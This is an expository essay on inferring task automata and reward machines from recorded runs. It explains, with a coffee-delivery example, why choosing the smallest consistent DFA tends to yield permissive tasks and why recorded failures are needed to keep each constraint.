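# Why choosing the automaton with the fewest states favours permissive versions of a task

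## What is a task automaton, and what does it mean to pick the smallest one?

The claim is that choosing the automaton with the fewest states, out of all those that fit a record of past runs, favours permissive versions of a task. The smallest automaton tends to accept orders of events that nobody has seen and to drop any constraint that no recorded run broke.

A task automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states. It is in exactly one state at a time, and each event it reads moves it to a next state, which may be the one it was already in. Some states are accepting, and a run counts as doing the task if the machine is in one of them when the events run out.

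Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, use these machines because many rewards depend on history. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet been served. An agent that ignores the history may learn never to make coffee, or to make it all the time. An automaton running alongside the agent keeps track of whatever part of the past still matters in its current state. Often nobody has written that automaton down, so Gaon and Brafman have the agent store its rewarded and unrewarded runs and pass them to a program that learns an automaton from them.

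### The coffee-and-office task

For example, a task might involve two events, the agent getting coffee (*c*) and the agent reaching the office (*o*). A trace is the finite sequence of events recorded in one run, such as *occo*. The intended task accepts any trace in which an *o* occurs at some point after a *c*.

The task is a standard one. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, set it in a grid of rooms with a constraint added: the agent must not step on the decorations, and an episode in which it does so ends without a reward. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a run on the same kind of grid. The agent steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, and goes down twice to the office. Step by step, the events are nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. Deleting the empty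 steps leaves the trace *co*. (Parac and colleagues also delete immediate repeats, so that *cco* becomes *co*. Without that step the two are different traces, and the difference matters further on.)

Leaving the decorations out, three states do the job:

- *Start*: no coffee yet. An *o* changes nothing, and a *c* leads to *carrying*.
- *Carrying*: coffee in hand. Another *c* changes nothing, and an *o* leads to *done*.
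- *Done*: the only accepting state. Both events loop back to it.

On the trace *occo*, the machine stays in *start* for the first *o*, moves to *carrying* on the first *c*, stays there for the second, and reaches *done* on the last *o*, so it accepts. In *ooc*, both visits to the office come too early, so the machine stays in *start* for each, then ends in *carrying* and rejects.

This machine is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of events, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives one next state for each pair of state and event. Its language is the set of all traces it accepts, and here that set is infinite.

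No DFA with fewer than three states has this language, because the empty trace, the trace *c* and the trace *co* must each lead to a different state. Only *co* is already a success, so it can't share a state with the other two. The empty trace and *c* can't share a state either, because an automaton that reached the same state after both would accept the same continuations after both, and adding *o* turns *c* into a success but leaves the empty trace a failure. In general, the smallest DFA for a language has one state for each distinct set of continuations that lead to acceptance, as Gao, Moreira and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Survey on Operational State Complexity*.

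A reward machine outputs a number after every event instead of one verdict at the end. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a Mealy machine, an automaton with outputs on its arrows. A reward machine for the coffee task can keep the three states, with 0 on every arrow except the *o* from *carrying* to *done*, which has a 1. Then *occo* yields 0, 0, 0, 1 and *ooc* yields three zeros. A record for such a machine contains a reward for every step, which is more information than a single label per trace. Whether the extra information affects the claim is a separate question.

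### Many automata fit one record

Suppose the record holds three runs. The agent succeeded after *co*, failed after *o* alone, and failed when neither event happened. An automaton is consistent with this record if it accepts *co* and rejects *o* and the empty trace. A reward machine is consistent if it reproduces every recorded reward in order.

A consistent automaton always exists, provided no trace carries two different labels. One example is the prefix tree, which starts from a root, gives each beginning of a recorded trace its own state, and accepts only the recorded successes. It fits the record perfectly but, as Merrill (2021) points out in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, does not generalise to new traces. Infinitely many languages agree with any finite record, because switching which traces a consistent automaton accepts and rejects within any finite set of unrecorded traces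 gives a language that still fits and that a finite automaton can still recognise. For a record that holds only successes, Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, describe two extremes, neither of which gives any insight into the data: an automaton that accepts exactly the recorded traces and a one-state automaton that accepts everything.

The usual rule is to choose a consistent automaton with the fewest states, called a state-minimal automaton. This differs from textbook minimisation, which starts with an automaton whose language is known and keeps that language the same. Gao and colleagues note that every such language has exactly one smallest DFA and that a fast algorithm finds it. When only a record is available, the language is unknown, and several automata with different languages can tie for the fewest states.

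The three-run record is a small example of this. One state is too few, since a one-state automaton accepts everything or nothing. With two states, the start must be rejecting, because the empty trace failed, and the other state must be accepting. An *o* from the start must loop, because *o* failed. A *c* from the start must lead to the accepting state, or else *co* would end back at the start. An *o* from the accepting state must stay there, because *co* succeeded. The transition on *c* from the accepting state is free, because no recorded run uses it. If it loops, the automaton accepts every trace with at least one *c*. If it leads back to the start, the automaton accepts every trace with an odd number of *c*s. Both automata have two states, one fewer than the intended task needs.

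People have several reasons to want few states. Bordais and Neider mention explanation, since a person can read a small automaton. In reinforcement learning, each extra state also gives the agent more to learn, because in Xu and colleagues' method it learns a separate table of action values for every state of the machine. A limit on size also makes the search finite. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026), which also seeks the smallest automaton that fits, uses an upper bound on the number of languages that N states can express, roughly 2 to the power (k − 1)·N·log N for k events. With two events and at most two states there are exactly 26 languages, and only the two just described fit the three-run record.

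Both Merrill and Xu and colleagues invoke Occam's razor. Merrill hopes that the less complex automaton will generalise well. Xu and colleagues also use the rule in a proof, since their guarantee that the agent ends up with an optimal policy requires a minimal machine at each round. The intuition behind the razor is reasonable, because when there are few candidates, one of them is less likely to fit by luck. But this argument concerns how often the chosen automaton will be wrong, not whether it will accept too much or too little.

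Finding the smallest consistent DFA is NP-hard. In *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) credit this result to Gold (1978) and Angluin (1978), and extend it to records that contain only the prefixes of one string. The problem is NP-hard even with only two events. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) repaired the proof of this in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, because Gold's original proof concerned Mealy machines and later adaptations to DFAs contained errors. In practice, Xu and colleagues use a logic solver to check whether a consistent machine exists with one state, then two, then three, and stop when they find one. Other programs start from the prefix tree and merge its states as long as the result stays consistent. RPNI, which *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging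 Algorithms* (2025) builds on, works this way. It is fast, but it is guaranteed to find the smallest automaton only when the record contains enough of the right traces.

All this assumes that the record is free of noise. If the rewards are noisy, a machine that reproduces every one of them becomes impractically large, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025). The paper's baseline method averages repeated samples first, then infers the minimal consistent machine as before. Parac and colleagues work with unreliable event detectors, so they don't require exact consistency. Their learner minimises the length of the machine's description plus a penalty for each example the machine gets wrong.

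### Errors in two directions

T is the language of the intended task, meaning the set of traces it accepts, and H is the language of the learned automaton. A permissive error is a trace in H but not in T, and a restrictive error is a trace in T but not in H. If T lies strictly inside H, the learned automaton makes only permissive errors and is a permissive version of the task in the full sense. If H lies strictly inside T, it makes only restrictive errors.

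The two-state automaton that accepts any trace with at least one *c* is permissive. It accepts every trace it should, because every trace with a *c* and a later *o* contains a *c*. But it also accepts every trace in which no *o* follows the first *c*, such as *c* alone or *oc*, so coffee counts as delivered even if it never reaches the office.

The alternative that requires an odd number of *c*s also accepts *c* alone, but it rejects *cco*, a valid delivery in which the agent visits the coffee machine twice. Neither this automaton's language nor the task's contains the other, so the two are incomparable, and neither is more permissive as a whole. This can happen when automata are ordered by inclusion of their languages, as Bordais and Neider order them, because inclusion is only a partial order. There may therefore be no single smallest language among the automata with at most n states that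 accept the recorded successes, so they look for a language-minimal automaton, meaning one whose language does not strictly contain any other candidate's. There may be several.

Automata that can't be compared by inclusion can still be compared by counting traces. There are 31 traces of at most four events, including the empty one, and the intended task accepts 16 of them. The table lists five automata, all consistent with the three-run record, and their errors on those 31 traces. One column for states includes any state that only rejects, and the other leaves it out.

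| What the automaton accepts | States, complete | States, partial | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A *c* and, later, an *o* (intended) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one *c* | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| An odd number of *c*s | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Exactly one *c* | 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Only *co* | 4 | 3 | 0 | 15 |

The odd-number automaton accepts 15 traces, one fewer than the intended task, but six of the 15 are wrong. The total alone would hide these errors, so it helps to measure precision and recall separately. Precision is the share of the learned automaton's traces that are correct, and recall is the share of correct traces that it accepts. On these short traces, the automaton that requires at least one *c* has a precision of 16 in 26 and perfect recall, while the one that accepts only *co* has perfect precision and a recall of 1 in 16.

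### Two ways to count states

A DFA is complete if every state has an arrow for every event. In a partial DFA some arrows may be missing, and a run that needs a missing arrow is rejected, whatever events follow. A partial DFA can be completed by adding one rejecting state, often called the dead state, whose arrows all lead back to itself, and sending all the missing arrows to it. *Incomplete Transition Complexity of Basic Operations on Finite Languages* (2013) defines the partial state count as the complete state count with the dead state left out. The two counts for one language therefore differ by at most one.

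Counting the dead state can change which automaton is smallest. A complete automaton for "exactly one *c*" needs a dead state for the second *c*, which gives it three states, the same as the intended task and one more than the two smallest automata. A partial automaton has no arrow for the second *c*, so it needs only two states and ties for smallest. An automaton that accepts only *co* has four states if it is complete but three if it is partial, the same number as the intended task. In general, a complete automaton needs one extra state for its first outright prohibition, which later prohibitions can share, while a partial automaton needs none. A claim that the smallest automaton is permissive or restrictive should therefore specify whether the states are counted in complete or partial automata.

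A missing arrow can also have a third meaning. In the encoding that Parac and colleagues use for reward machines, an event that matches no outgoing arrow leaves the machine where it is. Ignoring an event therefore adds nothing to the machine, while prohibiting one requires an explicit arrow to a rejecting state.

For the three-run record, the partial count leaves six smallest automata instead of two, because a first *o* can now loop or have no arrow, and a second *c* can loop, lead back to the start or have no arrow. Several of the six reject good deliveries, and all of them accept *c* on its own.

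## Why does merging states admit event orders nobody has seen?

All six automata accept *c* on its own because two states are too few to separate it from *co*. The successful run, *co*, has three beginnings: the empty trace, *c*, and *co* itself. The two recorded failures mean that the empty trace can't share a state with either of the others, so *c* and *co* must share the remaining state. That state accepts because *co* succeeded, so the automata accept *c* too.

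The prefix tree gives each of these beginnings its own state, so a two-state automaton is in effect the tree with two of its states merged. Merging keeps every trace that the automaton accepted before and often adds new ones.

### Every accepting run survives a merge

Take any automaton A and sort its states into groups, called blocks, so that each state is in exactly one block. Such a sorting is a partition, written π. The quotient automaton, written A/π, has one state for each block. Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues (2008), in *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction*, define it with two rules:

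- A block is accepting if at least one of its states is accepting.
- An arrow on an event leads from block B to block C if at least one state in B has an arrow on that event to at least one state in C.

The block that contains the old start state is the new start state. The theorem is that A/π accepts every trace that A accepts, written L(A) ⊆ L(A/π), where L(A) is the set of traces A accepts.

Suppose that A accepts a trace of n events by passing through the states q₀, q₁, …, qₙ. Replacing each state with its block gives a path in A/π, because each arrow of A between two states becomes an arrow on the same event between their blocks. The path begins in the start block because q₀ is the start state, and it ends in an accepting block because qₙ is accepting. So A/π accepts the trace as well.

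Dupont and Miclet (1998), in *Inférence grammaticale régulière*, credit this result to Fu and Booth (1975). It also applies when one partition is coarser than another, meaning that its blocks are unions of the other's blocks. The coarser partition's automaton accepts everything the finer one's accepts. Each time a learner merges states, the new language therefore contains the previous one.

The proof depends on the rule that a merged state has an arrow on *o* if at least one state in its block has one. This rule also causes the permissiveness, because a state with no arrow on *o* gains one when it is merged with a state that has one. A stricter rule, which kept an arrow only if every state in the block had it, could break the path of a recorded success, and the automaton would then no longer fit the record.

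A logic solver doesn't merge states, but the theorem still applies to the automaton it finds. We can group the beginnings of recorded successes by the state each one reaches in that automaton. Merging the prefix tree's states according to these groups gives a quotient whose arrows and accepting states all appear in the automaton, so the automaton accepts every sequence the quotient accepts. It may also accept others through its free transitions.

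The theorem compares the merged automaton with the automaton before the merge, not with the intended task. If the learner starts from a prefix tree that accepts only the recorded successes, the merged automaton accepts those successes and perhaps other sequences. Some of these others may be good deliveries, and a learner that accepted only the recorded successes would not generalise at all.

The theorem also treats a missing arrow as a rejection. Many learners instead store failed runs in the tree too, so a state can be accepting, rejecting or without a verdict. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* proves that, in this case, merging two compatible states keeps every verdict already defined. Merging therefore preserves recorded failures as well as recorded successes. It can only add verdicts to traces that had none, and some of those verdicts are rejections.

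### From one delivery to every possible trace

The smallest useful example is a record with one success, *co*, and no failures. Its prefix tree is a partial automaton with three states in a row, one for each prefix of *co* (including the empty one), and it accepts only *co*.

Merging the state for the empty trace with the state for *c* turns the arrow on *c* into a loop, because that arrow used to lead from one to the other. The arrow on *o* still leads to the accepting state. The new automaton has two states and accepts any number of *c*s, including none, followed by one *o*. This language is written c\*o, and up to length three it contains *o*, *co* and *cco*.

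This merge removes the requirement to get coffee first. Before the merge, an *o* led to success only from the state for *c*, which the agent could reach only by getting coffee. After the merge, the agent starts in that state, so it can succeed by going straight to the office, which it did in no recorded run.

Merging the two remaining states gives one accepting state with loops on both events. The resulting automaton accepts all 15 traces of up to three events, including the empty one, but only five of them are deliveries.

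Three states can be partitioned in five ways. For each partition, the table lists the language, the number of traces up to length three that it accepts, and how many of those the intended task rejects.

| Beginnings that share a state | What the automaton accepts | Accepted, up to length three | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only *co* | 1 | 0 |
| Empty trace and *c* | Any number of *c*s, then one *o* | 3 | 1 |
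| *c* and *co* | One *c*, then any number of *o*s | 3 | 1 |
| Empty trace and *co* | *co* repeated any number of times | 2 | 1 |
| All three | Everything | 15 | 10 |

Each of the three single merges loses a different part of the task. One accepts *o*, visiting the office without coffee. Another accepts *c*, getting coffee without taking it to the office. The third accepts the empty trace, so the agent succeeds by doing nothing. Each merge accepts more than the tree did, but none is a fully permissive version of the task, because all three still reject some good deliveries, such as *oco*.

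### Splices, loops and lost memory

One way merging creates new traces is by joining the beginning of one run to the end of another. Suppose the office also has mail, and the record holds two successful runs: coffee and then the office, and mail and then the mail room. If the learner merges the state after "coffee" with the state after "mail", the automaton also accepts coffee and then the mail room, and mail and then the office. Any sequence of events that led to either old state can now be followed by any sequence that was possible from either.

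Merging two states on the same path turns the path between them into a loop, as Heinz notes in *Learning Left-to-Right and Right-to-Left Iterative Languages*. The agent can then repeat that part of the path any number of times or skip it. In c\*o, repeating gives *cco* and *ccco*, and skipping gives *o*. Repeating is often harmless, since a second trip to the coffee machine does not spoil a delivery, but skipping removes the requirement to get coffee first.

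Loops also explain how merging can turn a finite language into an infinite one. A prefix tree has no cycles, as Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues (2016) point out in *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, so it accepts finitely many traces. They write that state-merging algorithms generalise by creating suitable cycles. This is the purpose of merging, and it works well when the recorded run contains a repeatable part.

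Merging states can remove a constraint on order because such a constraint makes the effect of an event depend on what happened earlier, and the automaton's only record of earlier events is its current state. In the coffee task, *o* completes the delivery after a *c* but does nothing at the start. If the past with coffee and the past without it lead to the same state, every continuation gets the same verdict after both, however the remaining arrows are arranged. The automaton must still accept the recorded success, so it also accepts *o* without coffee.

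To enforce an order constraint, an automaton therefore needs at least two states, one for before the required event has happened and one for after. A rule that minimises states will keep them separate only if merging them would contradict the record.

### Why one merge forces others

In a deterministic automaton, each state has at most one arrow for each event. A merge can break this rule if both old states had an arrow on *o* and the arrows led to different states, since the merged state then has two arrows on *o*. The usual repair is to merge the two targets as well, then their targets if necessary, until no state has two arrows for the same event. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, call these implied merges. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes the same repair, called folding, in the RPNI algorithm.

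The repair can require several more merges. In von Berg and Aichernig's example, the learner merges states 1 and 2 of a six-state tree. It must then merge 2 with 4, which in turn forces it to merge 4 with 5 and 3 with 6, leaving only two states.

Implied merges can also introduce errors that the chosen merge did not. Suppose the only recorded success is *coo*, in which the agent fetches coffee and then registers the office twice. The tree has four states in a row. Merging the state for *c* with the state for *co* gives a state with two arrows on *o*, one looping back to itself and one leading to the accepting state. Without further merges, the automaton accepts a *c* followed by one or more *o*s, and all of these traces are good deliveries.

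But the automaton is no longer deterministic, so the learner merges the two targets of *o*. This combines the merged state with the accepting state, and the result is accepting. The automaton now has two states and accepts a *c* followed by any number of *o*s, including none. The trace *c* alone now counts as a success, so the office visit is optional.

A textbook method makes an automaton deterministic without changing its language, by creating a new state for each set of old states the automaton might be in. Here it produces an automaton with three states that still requires the office visit. Learners of this kind don't use the method because they are designed to minimise states and it can add them. Dupont and colleagues call their own repair "merging for determinization" and state that the resulting automaton may accept a more general language than the original.

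Constraints on how many times an event occurs are especially easy to lose when states are merged. Dupont and Miclet consider the single trace *aaa*, whose tree has four states in a row. Merging the first with the last gives a three-state cycle that accepts only strings of *a*s whose length is a multiple of three. Merging any two of those states forces the third to join them, because the automaton must remain deterministic, and the result accepts any number of *a*s.

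### The search space and its border

Dupont, Miclet and Vidal (1994), in *What is the search space of Regular Inference?*, used these facts to describe learning automata from examples as a search through a lattice, which is an ordered set in which any two elements have a closest common element above them and another below. Here the elements are the partitions of the prefix tree's states, each with its quotient automaton. The prefix tree is at the bottom, and the automaton with all states merged, which accepts every trace over the recorded events, is at the top. Each step up merges two blocks of a partition, so by the inclusion theorem the language either stays the same or grows.

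The lattice for *co* has only the five elements in the table. The number of elements rises quickly with the size of the tree, and Dupont and Miclet give 8.5 × 10²³ partitions for 30 states. Some of the automata in the lattice are nondeterministic, which complicates a search restricted to DFAs. *What is the Search Space for the Inference of Non Deterministic, Unambiguous...* later concluded that the DFAs form their own lattice under suitable operators.

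The intended automaton is not always in the lattice, but it is there if the recorded successes are structurally complete for it. This means that the successes together use every arrow of the automaton, and at least one success ends in each accepting state. The right partition, which is not easy to find, then puts two beginnings in the same block if the intended automaton reaches the same state after both. The quotient has every arrow of the intended automaton because some run used it, and every accepting state is marked as accepting because some run ended there.

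Earlier definitions left out the condition on accepting states. Dupont and Miclet show why it is needed with an automaton that accepts only *a* and *ab*. The trace *ab* uses both arrows, but merging states in the tree built from *ab* alone cannot produce this automaton, because the state after *a* is not marked as accepting. If *a* is also a recorded success, the automaton is in the lattice.

The run *co* is not structurally complete for the coffee task, since it uses only two of the six arrows. The longer run *occoco* is enough on its own. In it, the agent visits the office too early, gets coffee twice, delivers it, and then makes one more trip to each place. This uses all six arrows and ends in *done*. The run's tree has seven states, which can be partitioned in 877 ways. One of these partitions gives the intended automaton, with the first two beginnings in *start*, the next two in *carrying*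 and the last three in *done*.

Without recorded failures, nothing would stop the learner from merging states all the way to the top of the lattice. Suppose the record also contains the two earlier failures, *o* and the empty trace. They rule out every automaton that accepts either of them. Dupont, Miclet and Vidal's border set consists of the automata that reject every recorded failure but would accept at least one after any further merge. If the search stays inside this lattice, the smallest consistent DFA is the smallest DFA in the border set, as Dupont and Miclet explain.

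The intended automaton is not in the border set for this record, because its *carrying* and *done* states can still merge without making the automaton accept *o* or the empty trace. Merging them gives the two-state automaton that accepts any trace with at least one *c*. This is a quotient of the intended automaton, so by the inclusion theorem all its errors are permissive. The learner could have returned the intended automaton, but it kept merging because the size rule rewards every further merge that the record allows.

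The automaton that requires an odd number of *c*s is also in the border set and has two states. It accepts *occoco*, which contains three *c*s, and uses all its arrows to do so. But it is not a quotient of the intended automaton, because it sends *oc* and *occ* to different states, although both belong in *carrying*, and merges other beginnings that the intended automaton keeps apart. The inclusion theorem therefore guarantees nothing about how its language compares with the task's, and the automaton rejects the good delivery *cco*.

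If the successes are structurally complete and the learned automaton only merges whole states of the intended one, it can make permissive errors but no restrictive ones. It may reject good traces if it also splits an intended state or if the successes never used some of the intended arrows. A smaller automaton can then accept fewer traces than a larger one. *Behavior-based model construction*, which covers learning models of systems from observed runs, makes a similar distinction. Merging states over-approximates the observed part of the system, but the model leaves out behaviour that nobody has observed, so "safety cannot be guaranteed in any direction".

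### Equivalent states and states that nothing separates

Merging two states adds no traces if the states are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same continuations lead to acceptance from both. Splicing a path into one state with a continuation from the other produces nothing new, because that continuation was already available from the first state. This holds even when the merge creates a loop, because each time a run jumps from one state to an equivalent one, the rest of the run would have been accepted or rejected in the same way without the jump.

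Ordinary minimisation merges only equivalent states, which leaves the language unchanged. *Advanced Automata Minimization* (2012) does the same for automata that read infinite sequences, using a suitable equivalence to reduce the number of states. Dupont and Miclet use language-preserving merges to prove that every DFA in a border set is minimal for its own language. If one were not, it would have two equivalent states, and merging them would give a smaller automaton that still rejects every recorded failure, so the original would not have been on the border.

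When a learner starts from the prefix tree for *co*, no two states are equivalent. The only successful continuation is *co* from the start, *o* from the next state, and the empty trace from the last. So every merge, even a correct one, adds traces. A merge is correct if the beginnings that lead to the two states are equivalent *in the intended task*. In *occoco*, for example, the empty trace and *o* have the same successful continuations, because an early visit to the office changes nothing. But the learner doesn't know the intended task, and even if it did, it couldn't try infinitely many continuations.

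The learner can only tell that two beginnings need different states if the record contains a success and a failure that extend them in the same way. For example, *c* and the empty trace need different states because *co* succeeds and *o* fails. To separate *c* from *co*, the record would need a failure on *c* itself, since *co* succeeds, or a failure on *cc* together with a success on *coc*. Without such a pair, the learner may merge the two.

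Learners differ in how readily they merge states. RPNI accepts the first merge that causes no conflict, without measuring how well the record supports it, as von Berg and Aichernig note. A later method, evidence-driven state merging, scores each possible merge higher the more pairs of states it combines without a conflict. Others use a fixed test, such as k-tails merging, which compares recorded continuations up to length k. Better evidence makes a bad merge less likely, but two states with few recorded continuations can pass any of these tests without being equivalent.

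Dupont and colleagues' train controller shows how similar a good merge and a bad one can look. The train's doors must stay closed while it is moving. At one point their learner merges a later state with the initial one. Both states have an arrow labelled "start", so this forces further merges. The new automaton accepts a run that the previous one rejected, in which the train starts, stops and starts again. Their program finds such new runs and asks the user about them, in this case whether the controller may restart the train after stopping it. A user would presumably say yes.

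Suppose that the doors can open before the train starts, and that the learner merges the state before "start" with the state after it. The automaton then allows the doors to open while the train is moving. This merge works the same way as the good one, and it also makes the automaton smaller. In Dupont and colleagues' record, a failure that the user supplied in advance prevents this merge. In that failure, the controller starts the train and immediately opens the doors.

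## Which constraints survive when the data hold only successes, or only a few failures?

If a record has no failures, the smallest consistent DFA has a single accepting state with every event looping back to it, so it accepts every trace. In the train example, without the failure that the user supplied, the learner could still have produced an automaton that allows the doors to open on a moving train, however many safe journeys the record contained.

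*A theoretical analysis of optimal and heuristic methods for DFA learning* (Radu, 2025) proves that if the record holds only successes, the smallest DFA that fits it accepts everything. Every DFA has at least one state, and the one-state DFA that accepts everything fits any record of successes. No other one-state DFA does, so the way ties are broken can't change the result. The content and number of the traces don't matter either, so ten thousand careful deliveries give the same automaton as one. By the same argument, if the record holds only failures, the smallest DFA rejects everything. Radu concludes that learning any task that accepts some traces and rejects others takes at least one success and one failure.

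### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no rule, whether or not it favours small automata, can recover every regular language from successes alone. The regular languages are the languages that DFAs can accept.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes the model. A learner receives an endless sequence of traces from the target language, in any order, with every trace of the language appearing at least once. Gold called such a sequence a text. After each trace the learner guesses a language, and it *identifies the target in the limit* if all its guesses are correct from some point on. Nobody tells it when it has reached that point. Gold had children in mind, who mostly hear correct sentences and rarely hear wrong ones marked as wrong.

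*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives a version of the proof that uses sets of integers, and it also works for traces. List all traces in order of length, and consider one task in which every trace succeeds and many others in which all but one do. Each of these tasks has a DFA. Suppose that some learner can identify all of them from successes.

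1. An adversary picks a trace *w*₁ and shows the learner all the others, in order. The learner must at some point guess "everything except *w*₁", or it fails on that task.
2. When it does, the adversary shows the earliest trace still missing from the text. It then picks another trace *w*₂ that it has not shown, and carries on as if *w*₂ had been the forbidden one all along.
3. The learner must at some point guess "everything except *w*₂", and the adversary switches again.

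If this goes on forever, every trace eventually appears, so the learner is reading a text for the task in which every trace succeeds. But it guesses wrongly infinitely often, so it fails to learn that task.

A trace missing from the data may be forbidden, or it may just not have come up yet. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, shows that a learner can resolve this if it knows that exactly one trace is forbidden. It guesses the earliest trace that has not appeared, and eventually its guess is right and stays right. The problem becomes impossible only when the possibilities also include a task with nothing forbidden. Charikar and colleagues fix this case by letting the learner make two guesses at a time, since one guess can always be that everything is allowed. Two guesses are no longer enough once the possibilities also include tasks with two forbidden traces.

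Shafer calls this problem over-generalisation. A learner that settles on too large a language will never see a success that contradicts it. The fewest-states rule makes this mistake on the first trace. A learner that always guesses exactly the traces it has seen never generalises. It identifies every finite language, but on an infinite one, such as the coffee task, it keeps changing its guess forever.

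The theorem concerns classes of languages. Any single language is trivial to identify, as Johnson points out, because a learner can always guess it. The theorem also depends on the class being large. For a class to be identifiable from successes alone, each language in it needs a finite set of successes that no strictly smaller language in the class contains. Dana Angluin proved this condition in 1980, and *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates it. Among all regular languages, the coffee task has no such set, because any finite set of deliveries is itself a regular language. If we fix a maximum number of states in advance, only finitely many languages remain, and we can build the set by taking, for each smaller language, one delivery that it lacks. Successes are then enough in principle, but only for a learner that prefers a small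 language to a small automaton.

Successes alone are enough for the less ambitious goal of producing new, correct examples. Charikar and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who showed that for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner that sees only members of the target language can always get to the point of producing new ones. An agent that only has to produce good runs might therefore not need to know the exact task, but an automaton that assigns rewards also has to judge bad runs.

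Labelled failures change the result. Gold called a sequence that covers every trace, with its label, an informant, and Li and colleagues note that a learner with an informant can identify any countable class. For the regular languages, the fewest-states rule is enough. The learner lists all DFAs from smallest to largest and always guesses the first one that fits the labels so far. Only finitely many DFAs come before the first one for the intended task, and each of them gives some trace the wrong label. That trace eventually appears in the sequence, and the learner moves on. With a text, which contains only successes, the first DFA that fits accepts everything, so the learner never moves on. The rule therefore isn't bound to be too permissive, but it needs labelled failures to rule out the smaller automata.

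### Why records lack failures

Many records resemble a text, which holds only successes, much more than an informant, which also holds failures. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of medical devices and self-driving cars, where recording a failure could mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) similarly notes that obtaining failures can mean crashing a car.

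Failures may be unavailable even where they would be harmless, because the log of a working system contains only what the system did. Bordais and Neider note that observers can see what a system is capable of but not what it cannot do. If a controller never opens the doors while the train is moving, nothing in its log shows that doing so is forbidden. Demonstrations also rarely include failures, since a person showing a robot how to deliver coffee will usually succeed.

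One way to make up for missing failures is to generate other runs to compare with the successes. Roy and colleagues describe work by Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), who looked for short logical formulas that distinguish demonstrations from random runs. Generating the random runs requires a model of the environment, and these runs may break the wrong constraints, for a reason the coffee task illustrates.

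### Adding failures one at a time

Start with the single success *co* and count states in complete DFAs. With no failures, one state is enough.

Now add the failure *o*, a visit to the office without coffee. The smallest automata that fit now have two states, and there are four of them:

- Two have a rejecting start. They are the automata from the three-run record, which require at least one *c* or an odd number of *c*s.
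- Two have an accepting start, which either event leaves for the rejecting state. In one of them either event also leads back, so it accepts every trace of even length. In the other, only an *o* leads back.

None of these is the intended task. The automaton that requires at least one *c* doesn't require the office visit, because the only recorded failure was a run without coffee, and "get coffee" is the simplest task that explains that failure.

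A second failure, the empty trace, rules out the two automata whose start state is accepting. A third, *c* alone, rules out the other two, so the learner now needs three states. All three failures are necessary for this, as the table shows.

| Failures recorded alongside the success *co* | Fewest states | Automata of that size that fit | What one of them accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Everything |
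| *o* | 2 | 4 | At least one *c* |
| *o* and the empty trace | 2 | 2 | At least one *c* |
| *c* and the empty trace | 2 | 4 | At least one *o* |
| *o* and *c* | 2 | 2 | Any trace of even length |
| *o*, *c* and the empty trace | 3 | 54 | A *c* and, later, an *o* (intended) |

Leaving out the failure *c* loses the office requirement, and leaving out *o* loses the coffee requirement. Leaving out the empty trace gives a rule that accepts only even-length traces, which isn't a permissive version of the task because it also rejects the good delivery *cco*. Even with all three failures, the intended automaton is one of 54 that tie for smallest.

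More failures of the same kind don't rule out the automaton that accepts any trace with at least one *c*. If the agent visits the office without coffee a million times, the record contains *o*, *oo*, *ooo* and so on, and this automaton rejects all of them with only two states. More successes don't rule it out either, because every good delivery contains a *c*. Only a run in which the agent gets coffee and fails to deliver it can contradict this automaton.

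### A violation for each constraint

If adding the same ending to two beginnings produces a success in one case and a failure in the other, the two beginnings must lead to different states. The three failures, together with the successes, separate every pair of beginnings of *co* in this way. If one of these failures is missing, two of the beginnings can share a state.

Suppose the intended task T combines several constraints, and let H be the language that remains when we drop one of them. H contains all of T, so no success can contradict it. A failure contradicts H only if H accepts it, which means the run broke the dropped constraint and no other. If the record has no such failure, an automaton for H is consistent with the record. If that automaton also has fewer states than the intended one, the fewest-states rule can't return the intended task, however long the record is. It may return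 H or a task whose automaton has even fewer states.

Each constraint whose removal saves a state therefore survives only if the data include a failure that breaks only that constraint and otherwise completes the task. Take the coffee task with its rule against stepping on decorations (*d*). A complete DFA for this task has four states, including the dead state that *d* leads to. A DFA that ignores decorations has only three. The failure *cd*, in which the agent gets coffee, steps on a decoration and stops, doesn't rule out the smaller DFA, which also rejects *cd* because the coffee was never delivered. The failure *cdo* does rule it out, because the agent goes on to deliver the coffee and the smaller DFA accepts the run.

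Random runs are a limited substitute for real failures because an agent that moves at random will mostly fail by never delivering coffee. Those runs can teach the learner that a delivery is necessary, but they contain few deliveries that failed only because of a decoration.

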